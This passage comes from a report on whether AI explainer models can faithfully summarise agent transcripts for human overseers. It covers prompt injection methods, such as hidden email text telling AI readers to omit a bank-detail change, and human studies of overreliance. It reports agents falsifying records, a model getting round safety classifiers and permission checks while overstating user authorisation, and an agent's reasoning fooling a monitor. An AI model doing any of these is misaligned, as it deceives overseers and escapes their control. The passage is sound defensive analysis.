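The weaker model may also give bad reasons for its correct warnings. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used openly available models as judges to review runs by customer-service and coding agents step by step and explain any errors they found. Experienced data scientists then checked the explanations. More capable judges did better, as did judges that reasoned for longer. About 88% of the best judge's warnings identified a real error, but only about 65% also explained it correctly,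 so nearly a quarter pointed to the right step for the wrong reason. The reviewers checked only steps that a judge had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

These are text explanations of agent runs, so they are better evidence here than exam scores. They suggest that a weaker model is a poor choice for explaining a run to an overseer, especially since weaker summarisers also wrote less useful summaries in the invented-language experiment. A weaker model may still be good enough for a narrow question with a definite answer, such as whether a command contacted an outside address.

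### Using several explainers

A panel of models from different developers might be less likely than a single explainer to share the agent's blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer for each item.

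Kohli used a standard formula, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), to estimate how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On this task, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On all three language tasks in the study, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote.

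Voting also failed in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

That last figure suggests that an overseer with several explainers would do better to open the transcript whenever any of them reports a concern than to take a vote. This works best when the explainers have different weaknesses. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, used 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. On the hardest cases, one of two models they analysed tended to reject successful runs and the other to accept failed ones. An overseer who investigated their disagreements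 would find some errors that one of the models had missed.

Using explainers from several developers produces more false alarms. If three explainers each wrongly flag 5% of sound runs, independently of one another, the overseer will have to investigate about 14% of sound runs. Each extra developer also needs access to the transcripts. The explainers have to read the record separately. In the Hugging Face investigation, the analyst that gave a second opinion was reviewing behaviour that another analyst had already described, and it excused the agent further.

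Comparing explainers can't reveal an error that all of them miss. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They asked two models about a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three sets of claims, 8–37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2–11% were. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as they would be if both were right.

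Models all fail on the same problem more often than comparisons between pairs of models would suggest. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model built from the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate because all 67 failed on only 17 problems, but no vote or choice among their answers could have produced the right answer to any of those problems.

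## Can planted text make an explainer mislead the overseer?

The models on a panel can all make the same mistake by accident, but someone can also try to cause a mistake by planting text for them to read. An explainer has to read much of what the agent read, including web pages, emails, code comments and tool output. Strangers wrote some of this text, and the agent itself wrote some of it. For example, after Anthropic's security incidents, Claude reviewed millions of transcripts that could have contained text written by strangers.

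Prompt injection works because language models can't reliably separate the text they should describe from the instructions they should follow. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In the older attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary text, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

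A language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one sequence of tokens, with nothing separating them, and predicts what comes next. Training can make it less likely to obey instructions in the outside material, but David C argues that this problem, unlike its counterpart in databases, may never be fully removed.

### From planted text to a false clean report

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices. A fraudster poses as a regular supplier and sends an email with hidden text meant for AI readers. The text leads the agent to replace the supplier's bank details with the fraudster's. The fraudster also claims in the text that the accounts department has already confirmed the change. The agent's transcript contains the email, the change and the payment, but no confirmation from anyone. The explainer reads the transcript and writes that the agent updated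 the supplier's bank details, as confirmed by accounts, and paid the invoice.

The explainer in this example treated a false statement as fact. This is harder to prevent than following a planted instruction, because an explainer's job is to take facts from the transcript. The fraudster could instead have told AI readers to leave the change of bank details out of their reports. An explainer that followed this instruction would have written that the agent paid the invoice, and the overseer would never have learned of the change.

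An overseer who reads the transcript might notice that nobody in accounts confirmed anything, but one who sees only the report cannot.

An explainer that misses 5% of bad runs through ordinary error might miss any of them, but an attacker can plant text in exactly the runs they want to hide. A developer who measures the miss rate on ordinary transcripts will therefore learn little about how the explainer performs under attack.

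### Manipulated summaries and reviews

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes how a researcher hid instructions in an email to a user of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini followed the instructions and added a false security alert that looked like a warning from Google. The recipient could not see the hidden text in the email, so reading the original would have been safer than reading the summary.

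Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google responded by updating its models to recognise planted text and by blocking phishing links. Google also said nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Blocking links makes sense against phishing, which often has to send the victim to a fake website, but it would not stop a false report that nothing is wrong, because the overseer doesn't have to click anything to be misled.

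In the other case, researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers. The newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 such papers by authors from 14 universities in eight countries, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18. Some of the hidden text asked for a favourable review or told the reviewer not to mention weaknesses. Other hidden text gave detailed frameworks for the assessment, which could steer a verdict less obviously.

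One author planned to withdraw the paper. Others defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who relied on AI, but a harmless instruction that leaves a recognisable trace in the review could catch them without asking for praise. Lin analyses the practice as a new form of research misconduct.

The papers are the closer parallel to an agent's transcript, because the party under review wrote the text that the reviewer had to read. But they are weaker evidence that planted text works. According to Nature, which Academica cites, it was unclear how often AI reviewers followed the planted instructions. In the email case, the researcher showed that Gemini did.

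### Who writes the misleading text

An outside attacker usually can't see what the explainer tells the overseer, so they can't easily find out which planted wording would mislead the overseer. This protects a company's private explainer more than one in a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can test wording on their own copy of the product.

The agent has more opportunities to plant text because it writes much of the transcript itself. It may also have been trained with AI graders and know roughly what AI readers look for. The agents that falsified records in the Hugging Face incident were trying to fool such a reader.

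Less dramatic cases occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In doing so, it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. These workarounds, together with a few cases in which the model started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight.

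If a transcript falsely states that the user approved something, the explainer may repeat the claim, whether the agent was lying or careless. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A company that used Mythos 5.1 as both agent and explainer might therefore have an explainer that believes the agent's exaggerations too readily.

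An agent can also mislead an explainer without addressing any reader. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation in its reasoning persuaded a monitor. A filter that searches for planted instructions would miss this, because the reasoning contained no instruction to a reviewer.

The overseer still needs to know who wrote the text, because the remedies differ. A company can block an outside attacker's website or email address, but if the company's own agent is deliberately deceiving reviewers, the company should stop using it. If an agent's ordinary self-justification misleads the explainer, the explainer needs fixing, and the agent's judgement may too.

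### How often injection succeeds in tests

The security firm Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, created with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. The version in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

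These scores depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 scored 2.0% on an earlier version, less than half the September figure. The September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which may explain much of the difference. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

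Gray Swan therefore also tests models with an automated attacker that learns from its attempts. It trained this attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer Claude models. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting, with and without probes, which check incoming material for planted instructions.

| Model | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
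|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the most resistant of these models on the benchmark of known attacks but the least resistant to the automated attacker. The automated test is harsher than most real attacks, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. Even so, a persistent attacker succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios with the probes turned on.

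A company reading millions of transcripts may prefer a cheap model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models at resisting adaptive attackers. On Gray Swan's benchmark it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but mostly when operating a graphical interface, which a text-only explainer doesn't do. A low price therefore doesn't rule a model out, but a company can't infer a model's resistance from its general ability or from a single test.

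Much of the protection comes from safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. But according to the September card, the attacks in Anthropic's browser test still succeed against recent models when the additional safeguards are off. A company that builds its own explainer on one of these models needs to check which safeguards it gets.

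Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Like the National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

None of these figures measures how often planted text produces a false clean report. Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, counts an attack as successful if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unintended payment. An attack on an explainer only has to make it write a misleading sentence or leave out an important one. That may be easier, since a slightly more favorable summary looks much less harmful than a stolen password. But explainers may also be harder to attack, because they never need to follow instructions in a transcript,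 whereas agents often have to act on what they read. Developers would have to test explainers directly to find out which effect is stronger.

The benchmark suggests that adding explainers gives limited protection. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked against many models, so one piece of planted text might mislead several explainers, or both the agent and its explainer.

### Defences and their limits

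David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The most important protections are ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do. One simple rule is to give a model only the permissions of the person whose text it is processing. For example, a model that reads strangers' emails shouldn't have access to tools that strangers may not use.

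An explainer needs permission to read the transcript and write a report, but not to send messages, change files or approve the agent's actions. Removing those other permissions stops planted text from making the explainer take harmful actions itself. The text can still make it write a false report, and software can't stop the overseer from believing that report. The overseer can reduce this risk by trusting each claim no more than its source deserves. In the invoice example, "accounts confirmed the change" came from an email, so it deserves no more trust than the email's sender.

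The overseer needs to know where each claim came from. Developers can mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting. David C says such marking makes attacks harder but doesn't create a real boundary inside the model.

Marks can also get lost in transcripts. If the agent reads a false claim in an email and repeats it in its notes, the software will record the notes as the agent's own writing. A later explainer then sees the claim twice, apparently from two sources. Marking also doesn't make a false claim less believable to an explainer that correctly treats it as data.

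Filters have a similar weakness. David C warns against blocking a list of known attack phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Anthropic's probes cut the automated attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, which is useful but far from complete. In Claude Code, an attack on the agent also has to get past the auto-mode classifier. An attack on an explainer may have to get past only the probes, because writing a false sentence involves no tool call for the classifier to block.

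Facts taken straight from logs are much harder to manipulate. Ordinary software can list the commands that ran, the addresses the agent contacted and the files it deleted, and planted text can't make it leave out a line. In the invoice example, the list would show that the bank details changed shortly before the payment, whatever the email claimed. But the logging has to happen outside the agent's reach, or the agent could falsify it. A list of actions also can't show whether an action was justified. The overseer would learn that the bank details changed, but would still have to ask the accounts department whether anyone approved the change.

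Fixed rules can also be applied to the model's inputs. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's FIDES approach uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what it can affect. This suits an agent, because a rule can stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment. It is harder to apply to an explainer, which can't describe the email without letting it influence the report. A rule could still require the report to label every statement that depends on outside text.

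The company could also compare the explanation with one from a second explainer that never sees the suspect text. It would remove emails, web pages and the agent's own commentary from the transcript, leaving only the task, the actions and the basic results. In the invoice example, the second explainer would report that the agent changed a supplier's bank details without a recorded approval. As with a panel, the overseer would check the transcript where the two explanations differ.

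The second explainer would also lack evidence it sometimes needs. It could not recognise a suspicious email it never saw, or tell that a strange command was a sensible response to an error message. The same trade-off applied to Anthropic's monitors when they worked without the agents' reasoning. Removing all suspect text is also hard, since file names and commands can contain words the agent chose.

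Logs can help even when an attack fails. David C advises recording enough to notice suspicious activity, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine their method. An explainer that finds text addressed to AI reviewers should therefore quote it in its report, even if the agent did nothing wrong. The overseer then knows that someone wanted to influence the explanation, and has a reason to read that transcript themselves.

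## Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

A wrong explanation does little harm if the overseer notices the mistake. Experiments suggest that people often miss such mistakes, but few of these experiments closely match the situation of an overseer reading a second model's account of an agent's run. The closest studies had people check a web agent's finished work. Others used exam problems, moral judgements, product reviews and mazes, where the explanation supports a single answer. Still others tested whether people read a command before approving it.

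### Checking a web agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, each participant ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers had designed the tasks so that the agent would sometimes fail. Although a person supervised every attempt, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

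The one wrong pizza order came from the participant who believed a log that listed three items when the cart held two. The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, though residency affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust the result anyway.

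These participants failed to catch errors in the agent's self-report. For the second study, the researchers wrote three other kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

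The researchers followed the agent's record even where it was false, so the specification showed a tick for any requirement the record listed as met. These summaries closely resemble what an explainer would write if it treated everything in the agent's record as true, although no second model produced them.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each design. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three tasks.

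| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants could also reply that they had too little information to decide, and for some tasks the researchers counted that as correct.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart may have done worst because it showed a sensible sequence of steps, while the errors lay in how the agent had carried them out. The specification did best, but people spent longer with it and opened the original record more often. They opened the record eight times with the specification, four with the flowchart and two with the citation summary. They may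 have caught more errors because they found the specification confusing and went back to the evidence.

The sample is too small to rank the designs reliably. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgements, and the best and worst designs differ by only six. Each design was also tested on different tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants did not agree on a favourite. On average they liked Magentic-UI's full display least, but the eight who also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put it first.

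### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passages and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with a copy of the standard display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

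The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) ÷ standard deviation

J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. The minus sign means participants were faster with the new interface.

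| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Share of judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in all judgements (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

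With the new interface, participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48, up from 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the agent's 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from the agent's right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old interface.

People who accepted a wrong answer felt more confident in it. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks, which were prominent and sometimes false. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere. These checks may have made them feel that they had verified the whole answer.

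A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and most of these intervals are very wide. The one for accuracy includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. Only the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers excludes zero, and only barely. That result compares just 11 judgements with 11 others. The calculation treats them as independent, but one person may have supplied several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The result is a good reason to test an interface for false confidence before relying on it, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

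The participants were also unusual overseers, and ordinary users might well catch fewer errors. All of them had experience with agents and knew they were there to judge the agent's answers. They could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Explanations of exam answers

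Larger experiments have tested explanations of single answers. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus each time they judged correctly.

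One group of 25 saw only the answer. A second group also saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Two more groups saw explanations that DeepSeek V3 wrote after the fact, which argued only for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
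|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary, describing reasoning that R1 had produced. This condition is the most like an AI explainer, although the summary described the solution to an exam problem rather than an agent's actions. People who read it still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

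Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgement, but their figures support a weaker claim. The one-sided argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by four percentage points, while the full reasoning left it unchanged and the summary lowered it slightly. All four explanations widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did, to 21 points. The two-sided explanation appeared to lower acceptance of wrong answers by seven points, but each figure is based on roughly 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

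The study offers stronger evidence that people are poor at telling which explanations help them. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who found R1's full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of its answers, and their judgements were right only 56% of the time. Those who found it unhelpful were right 67% of the time, because they grew suspicious of the answers, most of which were wrong. An overseer's satisfaction with a report is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

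Half the answers here were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 50%. This makes careless acceptance look worse than it would be in practice, because the same person would do far better with an explainer that is nearly always right. But the overseer would then have had little practice in finding the rare mistakes.

### Omissions and a confident tone

Whether people catch a flaw depends largely on the kind of flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one example each of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short description of a situation. The model gave its reasoning and then a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They then asked each participant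 whether the reasoning contained an error.

Participants reported an error in 69% of the examples with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact examples, so some of the correct reports were probably lucky guesses.

A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction or an invention because there is no wrong statement to point to. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, which would make their failure to report it less serious. But they could see both the picture and the description, and they were asked explicitly about errors. An overseer who reads only an explainer's report has neither advantage.

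Participants who missed a flaw rated their trust in the model at 3.1 on a 7-point scale, about the same as the 3.2 from those who had read intact reasoning. Those who spotted a flaw gave an average of 2.0. People do trust the model less when they notice an error, so the main problem is that they miss errors.

People noticed fewer errors when the explanations sounded confident. Park and colleagues rewrote the examples with either cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident ones such as "clearly" and "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50% of the cautious versions and 41% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed, so a developer who asked users only how much they trusted the explanations would have missed the harm of the confident wording.

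These participants read a model's defence of its own verdict, which is only similar to a second model's description of an agent. But a model can leave out a step or use a confident adverb in either kind of text. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation did both.

### Do explanations cause overreliance or cure it?

Researchers were arguing about this question well before there were AI agents to oversee. They call it overreliance when someone accepts an AI's wrong answer. The hope was that an explanation would expose a wrong answer, because a person could see that the reasons made no sense.

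Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could benefit from the other. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

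Working with the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't measurably improve it further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI's explanation also highlighted the words behind its choice. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. For the logic questions, a human had written the arguments, including those for the AI's wrong answers, so a well-written case for a wrong answer can evidently mislead people as easily as a clumsy one.

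The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its choice did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five studies, with 731 people, in which participants had to find the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

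On small and medium-sized mazes, showing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route. But when the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. In a further test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

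Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or check it. An explanation changes the choice only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. Following a line drawn across a large maze is far easier than searching for the exit, but checking a list of directions is not, because the person has to turn them back into a route. This also accounts for the earlier finding. Highlighted words in a beer review save little effort if a person has to read the whole review to know whether the highlights are fair, and following an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering the question.

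*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification regardless of the explanation.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check and the person has a reason to check it. Otherwise they tend to make no difference or to persuade. Reviewing a long transcript is hard, so it meets the first condition. But a prose report on it is usually not easy to check, because it resembles the written directions more than the line on the maze. Citing the exact command behind each claim makes the report easier to check.

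In the mazes, the AI's mistake was also always visible in its route, whereas an explainer's report may not show the mistake. If the software had drawn a plausible path around the wall, checking the line would have falsely reassured people. The specifications in the web-agent study were similarly misleading whenever they showed a tick for a requirement that the agent had only claimed to meet. An explanation can expose an error only if it contains some sign of it, and overseers most need to catch the explainers that leave that sign out.

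### Approval habits

Overseers who approve an agent's actions one by one face this choice about effort dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. And 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

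Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject them as a matter of taste, which is rarely a factor with routine commands.

To measure how many dangerous commands people let through, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

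Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer with real customer data, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more when more is at stake. The decline over a session could partly be due to less careful testers making more of the later decisions, because those who clicked without reading would have reached their fiftieth request sooner. Even allowing generously for these problems, a review that misses six out of seven dangerous commands is a weak safeguard.

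The detection rate was much higher in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Its developer reports the results in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threatening commands. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, but 35% of those that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords.

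The threat players missed most often was a command called "npm run analyze", which 65% of them approved. The name suggests a routine check on the size of a program. Just above the request, the game showed the agent's statement that it would run the project's existing analyser, followed by the script itself, which also sent the results to an outside address. The agent's description was accurate but left out this transfer, which was visible in the script two lines below. Most players evidently relied on the familiar name.

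The players probably did better than Anthropic's testers because they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. The testers saw one threat, without warning, among many harmless requests. Real work is more like the testers' situation, so the game's miss rate is probably too low for everyday use, although its time pressure raises the rate. scalex.dev notes both differences and doesn't present the game as an academic study.

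Neither result measures what happens when an explainer describes the command. An explainer that reported the outside address in its first sentence might have stopped many players from approving the script, but one that repeated the agent's remark would have given them another reason to approve it.

### Rejecting accounts that are right

People also reject sound answers. Exam-takers disbelieved 40% of the correct answers when they saw no explanation, and 25% even when they saw R1's full reasoning. In the browser game, players blocked a harmless change to a setting 59% of the time and the routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, some of them by blocking everything, but only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

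Making people more suspicious of an AI can reduce one kind of error but increase another. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that forced people to think before relying on an AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also fewer of its correct ones.

False alarms may have a more lasting effect by leading people to assume that warnings mean nothing. A permission request is in effect a warning, and in Claude Code it is nearly always a false one, which could explain why the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. In an older parallel, a large field study cited in *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads* (Pan, 2026) found that half of the Chrome users who clicked past a security warning did so in under two seconds. Tiredness or hurry could also explain both cases, and neither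 involves a written explanation. A closer case is that of Anthropic's own staff, who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, but the company doesn't say whether earlier false alarms had made them sceptical.

Even when the false alarm rate is low, most warnings can be false, because safe actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode has two stages. The first, a quick filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

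Suppose a human overseer received these warnings for 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The filter alone would produce about 850 false warnings and nine real ones, or about one real warning in ninety. Both stages together would produce about 40 false warnings and eight real ones, or one real warning in six. The filter alone would flag one more of the dangerous actions, but an overseer who had opened dozens of harmless cases in a row might well approve the next one without looking closely. In auto mode the classifier sends its objections back to the agent, so Anthropic has not measured how people would respond to them.

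The same trade-off is steepest for missing steps, the errors people are worst at catching. Park and colleagues asked AI models to look for errors in the reasoning that human participants had seen. With a general question about errors, the models found 31% of the missing steps. Listing the types of error to look for raised this to 79%, with the false alarm rate unchanged at 20%. Telling the models to search specifically for missing steps raised it to 90%, but they also reported an error in half of the intact examples.

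## How can an explainer be tested, and how much should a clean report count?

People often fail to notice when an explanation is wrong, so a developer needs to know how often an explainer errs before overseers rely on it. The developer can find out by running the explainer on transcripts where the truth is known.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the share of unsupported claims. A checker splits the explanation into claims and looks in the transcript for evidence of each. For example, according to one summary of the database run, the agent backed up 412 accounts, tested the backup and deleted the accounts. The transcript supports only the deletion, so two of the three claims are unsupported.

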